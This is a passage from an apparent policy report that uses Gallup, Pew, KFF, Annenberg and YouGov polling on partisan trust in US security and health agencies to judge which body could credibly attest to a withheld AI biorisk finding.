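Gallup offers two explanations for the 2023 gap. One is the *president-in-power effect*, in which people trust government more when their own party holds the White House. Gallup thought this largely explained why Republicans rated almost every agency poorly that year. The other is specific to the FBI, which had investigated the January 6, 2021, attack on the Capitol and Trump's alleged mishandling of classified documents.

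The president-in-power effect cannot fully explain the partisan gap in trust in the FBI. All 16 agencies that Gallup rated in 2023 belonged to the same Democratic administration, yet only the CDC had a gap as wide as the FBI's. Republican opinion of the FBI also first declined while a Republican was president. This suggests that Republicans were reacting partly to the FBI's investigations of Trump. An agency can lose one party's trust by reaching conclusions that hurt that party's leader, which is a risk for any attester whose findings have political consequences.

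The partisan gap in ratings of the FBI reversed in 2025. Republicans' positive ratings rose to 51% and Democrats' fell to 23%, turning a 44-point Democratic lead into a 28-point Republican lead. Democrats' ratings fell by roughly 45 points in two years, if the 2023 estimate is right, while Republicans' rose by about 27.

Gallup attributes the general improvement in Republicans' ratings largely to the change of administration. The news site GovExec (2025) connected the gains for the FBI and the Defense Department to Trump's choice of Kash Patel and Pete Hegseth to lead them. Gallup also noted that the FBI helped catch the suspect in the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk while the survey was under way. That may have raised the Republican figure, but it did not cause the flip, because Republicans already viewed the FBI more favorably than Democrats did in the Pew Research Center's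 August survey, before Kirk was killed on September 10.

Atske reported that in Pew's latest figures, from September 28 to October 4, 2026, 48% of adults viewed the FBI favorably, 36% viewed it unfavorably and 15% were not sure. Among those who gave an opinion, 57% were favorable. Comparing this with the two-thirds who were favorable in 2018 probably overstates the decline, because Pew has since moved from telephone to online surveys.

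People also seem to distinguish the FBI from its parent, the Justice Department. In the same Pew survey, 40% viewed the department favorably and 45% unfavorably, and Chalfant reported that only 27% gave it a positive job rating in Gallup's September survey. The FBI's reputation may therefore hold up in a bad year for the attorney general. But the parties' views of the FBI reversed so quickly between 2023 and 2025 that its standing with either party could change again before a finding became public.

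### The Department of Homeland Security

The Department of Homeland Security had the widest partisan gap of any agency Gallup rated in 2025, at 59 points. Its overall positive rating peaked at 59% in 2017, fell to a record low of 32% in 2024 and rose to 42% in 2025. The increase came from Republicans, 73% of whom rated it positively in 2025. Only 14% of Democrats did, down from at least half two years earlier.

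Pew asked about favorability instead and found the same flip. Democrats viewed the department more favorably than Republicans did in 2024, but by August 2025, 68% of Republicans and 26% of Democrats viewed it favorably, a gap of 42 points, according to Axios' *Got views on DOJ or ICE?* (2025). Gallup's gap was larger, mostly because many more Democrats viewed the department favorably than rated its work as good.

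Immigration dominates opinion of the Department of Homeland Security. Gallup attributed Republicans' ratings of Homeland Security and the Defense Department to the administration's use of both against illegal immigration and crime. Very few respondents can have had Homeland Security's work on biological threats in mind. Its ratings show how Democrats and Republicans would probably receive a statement from the department, but they are almost no evidence of whether either party thinks its scientists are competent.

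### The CIA, the NSA and the other intelligence agencies

The CIA is the only intelligence agency in Gallup's annual ratings apart from the FBI, which also investigates crimes. The CIA's positive rating fell from about 52% in 2022 to 46% in 2023, 40% in 2024 and a record low of about 30% in 2025, a steadier decline than the FBI's or the Defense Department's.

The CIA's rating fell in 2024 because the share of people with no opinion grew from about 1% to about 12%. The share calling its work poor went from 24% to 22%, and the share calling it only fair went from 29% to 26%. Among people who gave an opinion, the CIA's rating was almost the same in both years. The no-opinion share for NASA rose by almost as much in the same survey, so the cause may have been a change in the interviewing rather than anything the CIA did.

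The CIA's 10-point fall in 2025 was more serious and came mainly from Democrats. Gallup found that Democrats' ratings had worsened since 2024 for every agency except the Postal Service, while Republicans' ratings had improved for nearly all of them. If Republicans' rating of the CIA held steady or rose, Democrats' rating must have fallen by about 20 points or more to lower the overall figure by 10. Gallup linked the broad pattern to the change of president and named no event specific to the CIA.

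The partisan gap in ratings of the CIA also reversed. In 2023, Democrats rated the agency higher than Republicans did, and at least half of Democrats rated it positively. In Gallup's 2025 ratings of 17 agencies, the CIA was one of ten that Republicans rated much higher than Democrats did. Its gap was narrower than the Secret Service's 21 points, the smallest of the six widest gaps that Gallup listed. About 30% of all adults rated the CIA positively, so a gap under 21 points implies that at most roughly 40% of Republicans did.

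Republicans trust both the military and the CIA more than Democrats do, but they are far less enthusiastic about the CIA. A CIA warning about an AI model would face a skeptical audience in both parties, while a warning from the military would reach Republicans who largely trust the source.

Gallup left the NSA out of its ratings in 2023, 2024 and 2025, and Pew left it out of its 2026 list of 12 agencies, which also omitted the CIA and the Defense Department. The NSA is the agency that matters most for AI testing, and its director decides which models Executive Order 14409 covers.

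Opinion of the other agencies is only a loose guide to how people would see the NSA. Some may think of it as part of the military, since it belongs to the Defense Department and a general or admiral has usually run it. Others may think of it as a spy agency like the CIA, or remember the 2013 disclosures by Edward Snowden, a former contractor, about its collection of Americans' telephone records. Among Republicans, 88% had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the military in 2026, while fewer than half rated the CIA positively in 2025. The two questions differ, but the gap is large enough that Republicans might respond very differently to an official who called the NSA "the military's codebreakers" than to one who called it an intelligence agency.

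The University of Texas at Austin and the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a research organization, have run surveys on the intelligence agencies, with separate questions about how well they do particular jobs, such as preventing terrorist attacks, and how well they respect Americans' privacy and civil liberties. A single job rating combines the two, but a person could think the agencies good at finding out what an enemy is doing and still object to how they treat citizens. An attester also needs people to believe what it chooses to tell them, and a high score for effectiveness would not show that they do.

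### Majority trust in both parties

None of the three has majority trust in both parties on the usual measures. The military comes closest. Clear majorities of Republicans trust it in both the Gallup and Reagan surveys, but only 42% of Democrats had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in it in Gallup's June 2026 survey. The margin of error for a group that size is about 8 points, so a Democratic majority is possible but unlikely. On the stricter Reagan measure, Democratic trust has not reached a majority since 2018.

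Measured trust in the military depends heavily on whether "some" confidence counts. In Gallup's June survey, another 34% of Democrats had some confidence, bringing the share with at least some to 76%. KFF counts "some" as confidence when it asks about health agencies, and by that standard large majorities in both parties have confidence in the military. This looser standard may be more relevant for an attester, because a person with some confidence in the military may well accept a factual statement from it, at least if nobody they trust more disputes it.

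In 2019, majorities of both parties viewed the FBI favorably. In 2025, a bare majority of Republicans and fewer than a quarter of Democrats rated its work positively. Its overall favorability was 48% in October 2026. Majorities of both parties are unlikely to have viewed it favorably then, because Pew counts leaners as partisans, which leaves few people outside the two parties. The CIA's ratings were below 50% in both parties in 2025.

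## Partisan trust in the CDC, the FDA and scientists

Republicans now rate the CDC's work higher than Democrats do, though neither party rates it well. Republicans turned against the agency during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Democrats did so after President Trump returned to office in 2025 and made Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, his health secretary. Opinion of the FDA has moved in similar directions, but by less.

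Since 2021, Democrats have had much more confidence in scientists than Republicans have, even after Democrats lost faith in the health agencies.

### The CDC

Gallup first asked about the CDC's work in September 2003, when 66% of adults gave it a positive job rating. The figure was 61% in 2009, 60% in 2013 and 50% in November 2014, soon after Ebola reached the United States. It was back at 66% by December 2017, but it has not recovered from COVID-19 in the same way. The party figures in the table come from *CDC's public image craters yet again under RFK Jr* (Adkins, Axios, 2025) and *Job Ratings of Many Key Federal Agencies Decline* (Gallup, 2021).

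| Gallup survey | All adults | Republicans | Democrats | Party ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | 64% | 70% | 61% (without leaners) | Republicans |
| September 2021 | 40% | 16% | 72% (without leaners) | Democrats |
| September 2024 | 40% | 19% | 65% | Democrats by 46 |
| September 2025 | 31% | 29% | 34% | Democrats by 5 |
| September 2026 | 26% | 32% | 20% | Republicans by 12 |

Including leaners changes these figures modestly. In 2024, about 70% of people who called themselves Democrats rated the CDC positively, compared with 65% when leaners were included. The 2021 figure with leaners was therefore probably in the high 60s. With or without leaners, the party that rated the CDC more highly changed twice in seven years.

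Republican opinion of the CDC fell sharply between April 2019 and September 2021. Gallup did not ask about the agency in between, but KFF's polls help to date the change. KFF's president, Drew Altman, recalled that 85% of adults and 90% of Republicans trusted the CDC in early 2020, according to *Trust in CDC near pandemic-era low after vaccine schedule changes* (2026), an article from the news service of CIDRAP, an infectious-disease center at the University of Minnesota. By September 2020, KFF's figure for Republicans was about 60%. Much of the Republican decline therefore came while Trump was president, during months when he and the government's scientists often disagreed in public about the virus.

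Gallup offered two explanations in 2021 for the fall in the CDC's ratings. Critics had attacked the agency for changing its advice, particularly on masks, and the White House had passed to a Democrat. The change of president cannot explain the whole fall, because Republicans' ratings of the 13 agencies that Gallup measured in both years fell by an average of 25 points, while their rating of the CDC fell by 57 points, from 71% to 14%, excluding independents who lean Republican. Independents' rating of the CDC fell by 28 points, twice their average fall across the agencies.

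Republicans' ratings of the CDC barely recovered while Joe Biden was president. In September 2024, Gallup (2024) found that 60% of Republicans called its work poor, compared with 6% of Democrats.

Republicans' belief in the CDC's information fell much less than their approval of its work. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2025) reported that between 50% and 66% of Republicans and Republican leaners were somewhat or very confident that the CDC, the FDA and the NIH provided trustworthy information from April 2021 to September 2024. The question was about COVID-19 information until January 2023 and about public health information in general after that. In the same years, fewer than one Republican in five thought that the CDC was doing a good job.

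Most of the drop among Democrats came in a single year. The share of Democrats giving positive ratings fell 31 points between September 2024 and September 2025, and another 14 points in the following year. Kennedy took office on February 13, 2025. In June he removed all 17 members of the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines, arguing that public confidence required replacing the whole committee. In late August Trump dismissed the CDC's director, and its chief medical officer, Debra Houry, resigned. Gallup began its 2025 interviews within days of those departures. The CDC then dropped its recommendation that all children get several vaccines. In January 2026, according to CIDRAP, 53% of adults who had heard about the new schedule said it made them trust the health agencies less, and 14% said it made them trust the agencies more.

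Kennedy's decisions as secretary do not explain all of the decline, because nearly half of it came before he took office. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *ASAPH W30 Confidence in Health Care Providers and Federal Health Agencies Items* (2026) shows that 72% of adults had confidence in the CDC's information in September 2024. The figure was 67% in a survey that ended on February 10, 2025, three days before Kennedy's confirmation. It reached 61% that December and has stayed between 60% and 62% since. The early drop may have been a reaction to his nomination in November, to the new administration's January instruction that health agencies pause most public communications, or to the change of president.

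Annenberg repeatedly surveys largely the same people, most of whom joined in April 2021. The overall decline in trust it found is therefore better evidence that individuals changed their minds than Gallup's party figures, which come from a new sample each time.

Much of that change was a drop in strong confidence. The share who were "very confident" in the CDC fell from 29% in September 2024 to 13% in August 2026, while the share who were "somewhat confident" rose from 43% to 48%. Among Democrats and Democratic leaners, confidence in the three health agencies was between 87% and 94% before Trump returned to office and between 65% and 70% in August 2025. Among Republicans, it was between 56% and 61% that month. Republicans' confidence in the CDC and FDA had risen by about a quarter as much as Democrats' had fallen.

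KFF found a similar pattern in trust in the CDC's vaccine information. Democrats' trust fell from 88% in September 2023 to 64% in September 2025 and 55% in January 2026. Republicans' trust rose 11 points between 2023 and a poll that KFF released in May 2025, according to Altman's *The Sad State of Trust in the CDC and FDA*, but by September it was back to about four in ten.

In the same KFF poll, only 39% of Democrats and 46% of Republicans had confidence that the CDC and FDA could deal with outbreaks of diseases such as measles and bird flu, a task much closer to biological risk than vaccine advice. Democrats were still much more likely than Republicans to have confidence in the agencies on vaccine information.

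Republicans' ratings of the CDC have recovered less than their ratings of other agencies. The share of Republicans who rate the FBI positively roughly doubled between 2024 and 2025, to 51%, while the share who rate the CDC positively rose from 19% to 29%. Their positive rating of the CDC reached 32% in 2026, less than half its 2019 level. Republicans now rate the CDC higher than Democrats do, mainly because Democrats' ratings fell by 45 points between 2024 and 2026, while Republicans' rose by 13.

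Kennedy may be one reason for the weak recovery. The year before he took office he called the CDC "a cesspool of corruption", and in 2025 he told Congress that it was in trouble and needed fixing. Republicans who agree with him have little reason to praise the agency until they think he has fixed it. But Patel and Hegseth have also criticized the institutions they lead, and Republicans' ratings of those institutions rose much more. The pandemic probably left Republicans with objections to the CDC that a change of leadership does not remove.

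Democrats have viewed the CDC more favorably than its parent department, HHS. In August 2025, Kiley and Cerda found that 69% of Democrats viewed the CDC favorably, down 9 points in a year, while 47% viewed HHS favorably, down 21 points. Among Republicans, favorable views rose from 33% to 51% for HHS and from 33% to 40% for the CDC. Kennedy runs HHS directly, so opinions of him probably affect its favorability more than the CDC's. A year later, 44% of all adults viewed HHS favorably and 38% unfavorably, according to Atske.

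### The FDA

The FDA's job rating never reached the CDC's former level, so it had less room to fall. Gallup first asked about the agency in 2009, when 38% of adults rated its work positively, and the rating peaked at 46% in 2017. By 2026 the rating was almost the same as the CDC's. Confidence in the two agencies' information, as measured by Annenberg, has been nearly identical throughout.

| Measure and date | CDC | FDA |
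|---|---|---|
| Gallup job rating, April 2019 | 64% | 44% |
| Gallup job rating, September 2021 | 40% | 40% |
| Gallup job rating, September 2024 | 40% | 34% |
| Gallup job rating, September 2025 | 31% | 27% |
| Gallup job rating, September 2026 | 26% | 25% |
| Annenberg confidence, September 2024 | 72% | 73% |
| Annenberg confidence, August 2025 | 64% | 63% |
| Annenberg confidence, August 2026 | 61% | 59% |

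The agencies' ratings first diverged during the pandemic. Between 2019 and 2021, the CDC's fell 24 points and the FDA's fell only 4. Gallup found that Democrats' rating of the FDA rose from 37% to 62%, their largest increase for any agency, which offset most of the losses among everyone else. In 2019, Democrats had been less favorable than average toward the FDA, while their rating of the CDC was already 61% and had less room to rise.

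Democrats' positive rating of the FDA then fell 13 points while Biden was still president, to 49% in September 2024, although their rating of the CDC had hardly moved since 2021. Only about 200 Democrats answered the 2024 question, so the fall is not much larger than sampling error could produce. If the fall is real, the 2022 infant formula shortage may have contributed, since critics in both parties accused the FDA of responding slowly.

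Republicans were also less hostile to the FDA than to the CDC. In 2024, 23% of them rated the FDA positively and 45% called its work poor, compared with 18% and 60% for the CDC. The partisan gap on the FDA was 26 points, half the gap on the CDC in the same survey (52 points, excluding independents who lean toward a party). During the pandemic, the CDC issued the advice on masks, distancing and isolation that many Republicans resented, while the FDA mainly authorized tests, treatments and vaccines, some of which Trump had promoted.

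Republicans probably also came to rate the FDA higher than Democrats did, a year before the same happened with the CDC. In its 2025 report, Gallup named three agencies that Democrats rated significantly higher than Republicans did, and three, including the CDC, that both parties rated about equally low. Republicans rated ten of the other eleven much higher than Democrats did. The FDA was among those eleven, and the one exception was probably NASA, which a majority of Democrats rated positively.

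In KFF figures published in July 2026, 56% of Republicans and 52% of Democrats trusted the FDA for reliable health information, a gap small enough to be sampling error. Democrats still trusted the CDC more than Republicans did, by 58% to 49%. Several 2026 polls, including this one, differ on which party trusts the CDC more.

Over a longer period, trust in the CDC and the FDA changed by almost the same amount. KFF found that between 2023 and the spring of 2025, Democrats' trust in vaccine information fell 18 points for the CDC and 19 for the FDA, while Republicans' trust rose 11 and 10 points, respectively. Trust in the NIH, which Gallup does not rate, also fell in Annenberg's surveys, from 74% in September 2024 to 61% in August 2026. Most people know little about how the three agencies' work differs, and many may be rating federal health agencies in general.

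In an April 2026 KFF poll, 40% of respondents were confident that the CDC could act without interference from outside interests, and 36% were confident that the FDA could. Democrats were more confident in the CDC than Republicans were (47% compared with 37%), but no party's confidence in the FDA exceeded 40%.

### Scientists

The Pew Research Center asks people how much confidence they have in scientists "to act in the best interests of the public". In April 2020, 87% had a great deal or a fair amount. The share fell to 73% in 2023 and was 76% in October 2024, when Pew surveyed nearly 10,000 adults, according to Axios' *Americans are divided over scientists' part in making policies* (2024). The latest figure is 77%, from a survey of 5,111 adults in Pew's *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* (January 2026).

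The latest figure reflects confidence among 90% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans, including leaners. The parties must have been much closer in early 2020, because overall confidence could not have reached 87% with Republicans far behind. Republicans' confidence fell sharply in the first two years of the pandemic and is still far below where it started. Pew Research Center describes the partisan gap as broadly similar in every survey since 2021.

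The partisan gap in trust in scientists did not reverse when the gap in trust in the agencies did. Democrats' rating of the CDC fell by 31 points between September 2024 and September 2025, but Pew found that neither party's view of scientists had changed much over roughly the same period. Annenberg's finding that people trust the agencies' career scientists more than their leaders is consistent with this. Many Democrats seem to think that politicians have damaged the CDC, and to see scientists as victims of that damage. Pew's survey came before the CDC's ratings fell further in 2026, but a reversal since then would have required Democrats' 25-point lead in trust in scientists to disappear within a year.

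Republicans' trust in scientists also did not recover when their party regained the White House, although their views of the Justice Department, the FBI and Homeland Security improved by large margins in 2025. Scientists are not a government agency that a new president can take over, so Republicans may not see them as having changed.

The General Social Survey, which researchers at the University of Chicago have run since 1972, asks whether people have a great deal of confidence, only some or hardly any in the people running the scientific community. According to *The surprising truth about trust in science*, the share with at least some confidence stayed above 80% from 1973 to 2024. The share with a great deal of confidence fell from 48% in 2021 to 39% in 2022.

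Trust in science held steady overall but fell among conservatives. *Politicization of Science in the Public Sphere* (Gauchat, 2012) used the survey to compare conservatives, moderates and liberals. In 1974 conservatives had the most trust in science of the three groups, and by 2010 they had the least. The share of conservatives with a great deal of confidence fell from about 48% to about 35%, while trust among moderates and liberals was fairly stable.

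Gauchat tested three predictions: that trust would grow as people became better educated, that it would decline throughout society, and that it would decline only among conservatives, as science became associated with government regulation and as a conservative movement organized against it. The survey results fitted the third prediction. The decline was especially marked among conservatives with college degrees, so ignorance of science is a poor explanation.

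Gauchat measured ideology rather than party. Many conservatives in 1974 were Southern Democrats, and the people who call themselves conservative have changed since then. The gap between the parties was still modest just before the pandemic. The Associated Press reported in January 2022 that 51% of Democrats and 42% of Republicans had a great deal of confidence in 2018, compared with 64% and 34% in 2021. Together the two analyses suggest a gradual shift among conservatives over several decades, followed by a rapid split between the parties during the pandemic.

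That shift among conservatives took more than thirty years and continued under presidents of both parties. The party with more trust in the CDC, by contrast, changed in 2021 and again in 2026, each time after a change of president. Democrats would therefore probably be more likely than Republicans to believe a statement from independent scientists for years to come, whoever is president, but nobody could safely predict which party will be more likely to believe the CDC in 2030.

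### State health departments and doctors

State and local health departments have also lost trust since Trump's return, but less than the CDC. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health found that between spring 2025 and spring 2026, trust in recommendations from state health departments fell from 80% to 66%, and from local health departments from 82% to 70%. Trust in the CDC's recommendations fell from 77% to 50%, and trust in the FDA's was 53% in 2026. Most of the state and local departments' lead over the CDC opened during that year.

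Trust in these departments differs by party. In KFF's spring 2025 poll, 83% of Democrats and 51% of Republicans trusted their local health department for reliable vaccine information, a wider gap than for the CDC in the same poll. Altman did not know whether trust in state health departments changes when a new governor takes over. People seem to distinguish the departments from the politicians above them. In figures KFF published in July 2026, only 38% trusted their state government officials for health information, including 50% of Democrats and 34% of Republicans.

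People trust their own doctors nearly as much as they did in 2024. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,904 adults in August 2026 and found that 87% had confidence in health information from their doctor, nurse or other primary provider, compared with 88% in September 2024. Over the same period, the gap in confidence between these providers and the three federal agencies grew from 14–16 points to 26–28 points. KFF's July figure for doctors was 86%, with large majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents.

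Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, suggested in December 2025 that the agencies' loss of trust was only part of a wider loss of trust in medicine. He cited a study that found falling trust in doctors and hospitals, using data from the COVID States Project, a group of universities that ran large online surveys. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Appendix* (2026) responds by comparing that data with Annenberg's own. The decline in the COVID States data came mostly before 2023, and in both data sets trust in doctors and in the agencies was stable in 2023 and 2024. The study also counted only people who trusted doctors and hospitals "a lot". That share fell by 22 points, but the fall was only 6 points when people with "some" trust were included.

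Annenberg has an interest in defending its own survey, but the timing supports its argument. In 2025, its figures for trust in the agencies fell by more than ten points, while its figure for doctors did not change. A general loss of trust in medicine would have lowered both.

Trust in a personal doctor does not extend to medicine as an institution. In June 2026, 28% of adults told Gallup (2026) that they had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in "the medical system", and another 39% had some. People know their own doctor, and they can change doctors if they lose confidence.

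Republicans can trust political leaders about as much as their own child's doctor. In the spring 2025 KFF poll, 73% of Republicans trusted their child's pediatrician for vaccine information, while 74% trusted Trump and 73% trusted Kennedy. By July 2026, when KFF asked about health information in general, only 61% of Republicans trusted Trump and 64% trusted Kennedy.

Adults trust medical associations less than their own doctors but more than the federal agencies. In Annenberg's February 2026 survey, 77% of adults had confidence in the American Academy of Pediatrics, while 59% thought that the CDC gave trustworthy information about vaccine safety. When asked whose advice they would accept if the American Medical Association and the CDC disagreed about a vaccine, 34% chose the association, 15% chose the CDC and about half chose neither, CIDRAP reported.

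Medical associations, state health departments and family doctors could comment on a withheld AI biorisk finding but could not attest to it, because they do not usually see classified tests or a developer's unpublished results.

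## The two groups compared, and why trust changes sides

When the same survey asks about both groups of agencies in the same words, Republicans and Democrats differ much less in their trust of the health agencies than of the security agencies. But neither party trusts any health agency as much as Republicans trust the Defense Department. Which party has more trust in an agency often depends on who is president, but the gap between the parties shifts much more for some agencies than for others, so the president can't be the whole explanation.

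### Both groups in one survey

The best direct comparison is YouGov's *Trust in Government Agencies* (2026), a poll of 1,063 adult citizens conducted on February 9–11, 2026. Respondents rated 25 federal agencies on a scale from "very trustworthy" to "very untrustworthy", with a neutral option in the middle. The table combines the two positive answers as trust and the two negative ones as distrust. The party columns leave out most people who lean toward a party, because YouGov counts self-described independents separately.

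| Agency | Democrats: trust | Republicans: trust | Partisan gap | Democrats: distrust | Republicans: distrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 36% | 32% | Democrats by 4 | 25% | 25% |
| FDA | 39% | 47% | Republicans by 8 | 28% | 28% |
| CDC | 51% | 33% | Democrats by 18 | 26% | 37% |
| CIA | 17% | 41% | Republicans by 24 | 41% | 24% |
| FBI | 23% | 52% | Republicans by 29 | 45% | 18% |
| NSA | 20% | 51% | Republicans by 31 | 39% | 12% |
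| Defense Department | 16% | 62% | Republicans by 46 | 50% | 8% |
| Homeland Security | 12% | 60% | Republicans by 48 | 63% | 8% |

The NIH has the smallest partisan gap, at 4 points. The FDA has the highest floor (the level of trust in whichever party trusts the agency less), at 39% among Democrats. With 348 Democrats and 285 Republicans in the sample, the margin of error on a gap is 9 or 10 points, so it isn't clear which party trusts the NIH or the FDA more. The FDA's floor is also too close to the CDC's (33%) and the NIH's (32%) to rank the three with confidence. YouGov's respondents chose to join its panel, so these margins are less dependable than those of surveys that recruit at random.

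The floors are 32% to 39% for the three health agencies and 12% to 23% for the five security agencies, a difference much larger than sampling error. Half of Democrats distrust the Defense Department and nearly two-thirds distrust Homeland Security, while the highest distrust of any health agency is 37%, among Republicans for the CDC.

Some of the health agencies' advantage reflects indifference, since about four in ten people in each party gave the NIH a neutral answer or said they didn't know. Independents trust the FDA less (25%) than either party does, so a floor based on the two parties overstates how widely people would accept its word.

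YouGov also asked about the NSA, which Gallup and Pew leave out. Republicans' trust in it (51%) is about midway between their trust in the Defense Department and in the CIA. Democrats distrust all three agencies.

The 18-point Democratic lead on the CDC is close to the 12-point lead KFF found a month earlier, when it asked about vaccine information.

A later poll cannot extend the comparison because it did not ask about confidence in any health agency. On September 18–21, 2026, The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,401 registered voters how much confidence they had in the Department of War, Homeland Security, the CIA, NATO, the United Nations and the news media.

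Among all adults, security agencies and public health agencies are viewed about equally favorably. In Pew's survey of September 28 to October 4, 2026, Atske reported favorability of between 43% and 48% for the FBI, Homeland Security, the CDC and HHS. A White House official who looked only at those numbers would miss that the choice of attester largely determines which party will listen.

### The president-in-power effect

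Political scientists have studied the president-in-power effect mostly with questions about the government as a whole. Morisi, Jost and Singh (2019) compared people's trust under presidents who did and did not share their ideology. According to Pacific Standard's *Many Conservatives Only Trust Government When Their Party Is in Power*, they used 48 surveys from the early 1970s to 2016. Twenty came from the American National Election Studies (ANES), which asks how much people trust the federal government "to do what is right", and 28 came from the General Social Survey.

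The study found that both conservatives and liberals trusted the government more under a like-minded president, and that the difference was larger among conservatives. LSE's *Republicans trust the government more than Democrats do under their own presidents* (2019), a summary of the study, gives the sizes. In the ANES, the difference was 7 points for conservatives and 1 point for liberals. In the General Social Survey, it was 16 points for conservatives and 10 for liberals. Republicans and Democrats showed a similar asymmetry.

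Morisi and his colleagues concluded that liberals and conservatives are not equally biased, and that conservatives' opposition to "big government" may be partly opposition to Democratic government. Conservatives' trust moves 6 points more than liberals' in both sets of surveys, which gives that reading some support. But while liberals' trust barely changes in the ANES, it changes a good deal in the General Social Survey, though less than conservatives' does.

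Later evidence shows that Democrats' trust also shifted sharply. *Trump's 2024 victory flipped the psychological differences between liberals and conservatives* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study that followed American voters for 20 weeks. After Trump won, Democrats reported less trust in institutions, less optimism and more cynicism. Because the researchers questioned the same people repeatedly, people changing parties cannot explain the fall in trust. The fall also fits the early drop in confidence in the CDC's information, some of which came before Trump's health secretary took office.

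National averages hide most of this partisan shift. Semafor's *Americans' trust in govt nears five-decade low, poll finds* (2025) reported that 41% of adults in Gallup's 2025 survey trusted the executive branch a great deal or a fair amount. That was about the same as in Biden's last year, although the parties' views had shifted substantially.

### Three changes of president

If the effect alone explained trust in agencies, each change of president would raise the winning party's trust in every agency and lower the losing party's, by similar amounts. The three most recent changes fit that prediction to very different degrees.

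**2017, from Obama to Trump.** Trust in government as a whole moved as expected. Center for American Progress' *New Polling from CAP and Hart Research Associates*, from a liberal advocacy group, reported that it "cratered" among Democrats and rose significantly among Republicans. The record for particular agencies is mixed. Kiley and Cerda note that in Pew's telephone surveys through 2020, each party tended to see the Justice Department and Homeland Security more favorably when it held the presidency, though the gaps were smaller than they are now. The effect clearly failed to hold for the FBI. Pew Research Center found that Republicans' opinion of it slipped during Trump's first year, when the effect predicted a rise. More than two years into Trump's term, the parties' views of the CDC still hardly differed.

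The 2021 change from Trump to Biden fits the pattern best. While Biden was president, Pew Research Center's *Americans see many federal agencies favorably* reported that Democrats had favorable views of all 16 agencies in its survey, while Republicans viewed 11 of them more unfavorably than favorably. Democrats also became the more positive party on the CDC and the FDA, and by 2023 on the FBI, the CIA, the Defense Department and Homeland Security.

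Control of the White House does not fully explain these shifts. Much of the collapse in Republican trust in the CDC came in 2020, while Trump was still in office. Democrats' confidence in the military slipped during Biden's first year and stayed below Republicans'.

Pew asked the same favorability question online in 2024, under Biden, and in August 2025, under Trump, so its figures show how far opinion of each agency moved. The last column gives the change in the partisan gap. Homeland Security went from 16 points more favorable among Democrats to 42 points more favorable among Republicans, a shift of 58 points.

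| Agency | Republicans, 2024 to 2025 | Democrats, 2024 to 2025 | Shift toward Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security | 41% to 68% | 57% to 26% | 58 points |
| Justice Department | 33% to 51% | 55% to 28% | 45 points |
| HHS | 33% to 51% | 68% to 47% | 39 points |
| CDC | 33% to 40% | 78% to 69% | 16 points |
| Federal Reserve | 35% to 41% | About 60% in both years | About 6 points |

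Opinion of the FBI moved about as much as opinion of the Justice Department. Every shift was in the predicted direction, but one was nearly ten times as large as another. All of these agencies had the same change of president, so something about the agencies themselves must explain why the shifts differed so much in size.

Democrats also moved further than Republicans on four of the five, the opposite of what Morisi and colleagues found. One possible reason is that the losing party reacts more strongly than the winning one. In 2021, when Republicans had lost, their ratings of 13 agencies fell by an average of 25 points, as much as the Democrats' largest gain for any single agency. Another is that Democrats in 2025 were responding to unusual upheaval inside the agencies. If so, the pattern that Morisi and colleagues found may return under a more conventional president. Three changes of president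 are too few to choose between these explanations.

If losses in trust do exceed gains, trust should decline as the parties alternate in the White House, and that is roughly what has happened. Gallup compared its 2025 ratings with those from 2019, when Trump was also president. Democrats were less positive in 2025 about every agency measured in both years. Republicans were more positive about only one, Homeland Security.

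The CDC is the most important case in which the prediction failed. Republicans' job rating of the agency should have risen back toward its 2019 level under a Republican president, but by Adkins's figures it was still 38 points below that level in September 2026. The prediction was fully correct for Democrats.

Chalfant reported in 2026 that Republican support for Cabinet agencies was falling, which suggests the effect can also wear off while the president is still in office.

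### Why some agencies swing further than others

New agency heads could also explain the shift, because they arrive with the new president. Republicans' ratings of the Defense Department and the FBI jumped under Hegseth and Patel, as GovExec noted. The Federal Reserve, which sets interest rates, kept its chair, Jerome Powell, through the change of president, and opinion of it hardly moved. This pattern suggests that leadership matters, but agencies with new leaders also tended to get new policies, and we cannot tell from the surveys which of the two changed opinion. A popular new head also doesn't guarantee a recovery, as Kennedy's time overseeing the CDC shows.

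Voters take cues from the party leaders they support, which explains some of the cases where the president-in-power effect fails. Republican opinion of the FBI fell in 2017, and of the CDC in 2020, when Trump was publicly at odds with each agency's officials. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) is a more recent example. Trump talked in January 2025 about getting rid of it, and that September its positive job rating was 26%, down from 46% a year earlier. GovExec listed it among the agencies that Democrats rated lower without a matching Republican increase. A president who criticizes an agency he runs can evidently cancel the boost it would otherwise get from his party's voters.

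An agency's involvement in a single divisive issue best explains the size of its partisan gap in trust. FEMA, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), and Customs and Border Protection all belong to the Department of Homeland Security, so they share a president and a department head. In YouGov's February survey, 57% of Republicans and 5% of Democrats trusted ICE, 65% and 13% trusted Customs and Border Protection, and 37% and 38% trusted FEMA. Immigration divides the parties over the first two agencies but has little to do with FEMA. The divide over ICE predates the present administration. In Pew's telephone surveys from 2018 to 2020, Republicans already viewed ICE more favorably than Democrats did.

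The health agencies show the same pattern on a smaller scale. The CDC, FDA and NIH all answer to Kennedy, but their partisan gaps in YouGov's survey were 18, 8 and 4 points. People fought over the CDC's pandemic advice and are now fighting over its vaccine schedule. The NIH funds research, which few voters follow.

Performance also matters, at least when a failure is obvious. The Secret Service's positive rating in Gallup's surveys fell from 55% in September 2023 to 32% a year later, after a gunman wounded Trump at a rally in Butler, Pennsylvania. Biden was president throughout. Republicans' rating of the agency has since recovered.

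### Agencies that both parties trust

Trust in the National Park Service and the National Weather Service has not swung between the parties. Kiley and Cerda found in August 2025 that 78% of Republicans and 79% of Democrats viewed the Park Service favorably, as did 75% and 81% for the Weather Service. Fourteen months later, Atske reported that overall views were 73% favorable and 9% unfavorable for the Park Service, and 72% favorable and 13% unfavorable for the Weather Service, with positive views across the political spectrum. YouGov, which asked a stricter question, found that 61% of Republicans and 60% of Democrats trusted the Park Service.

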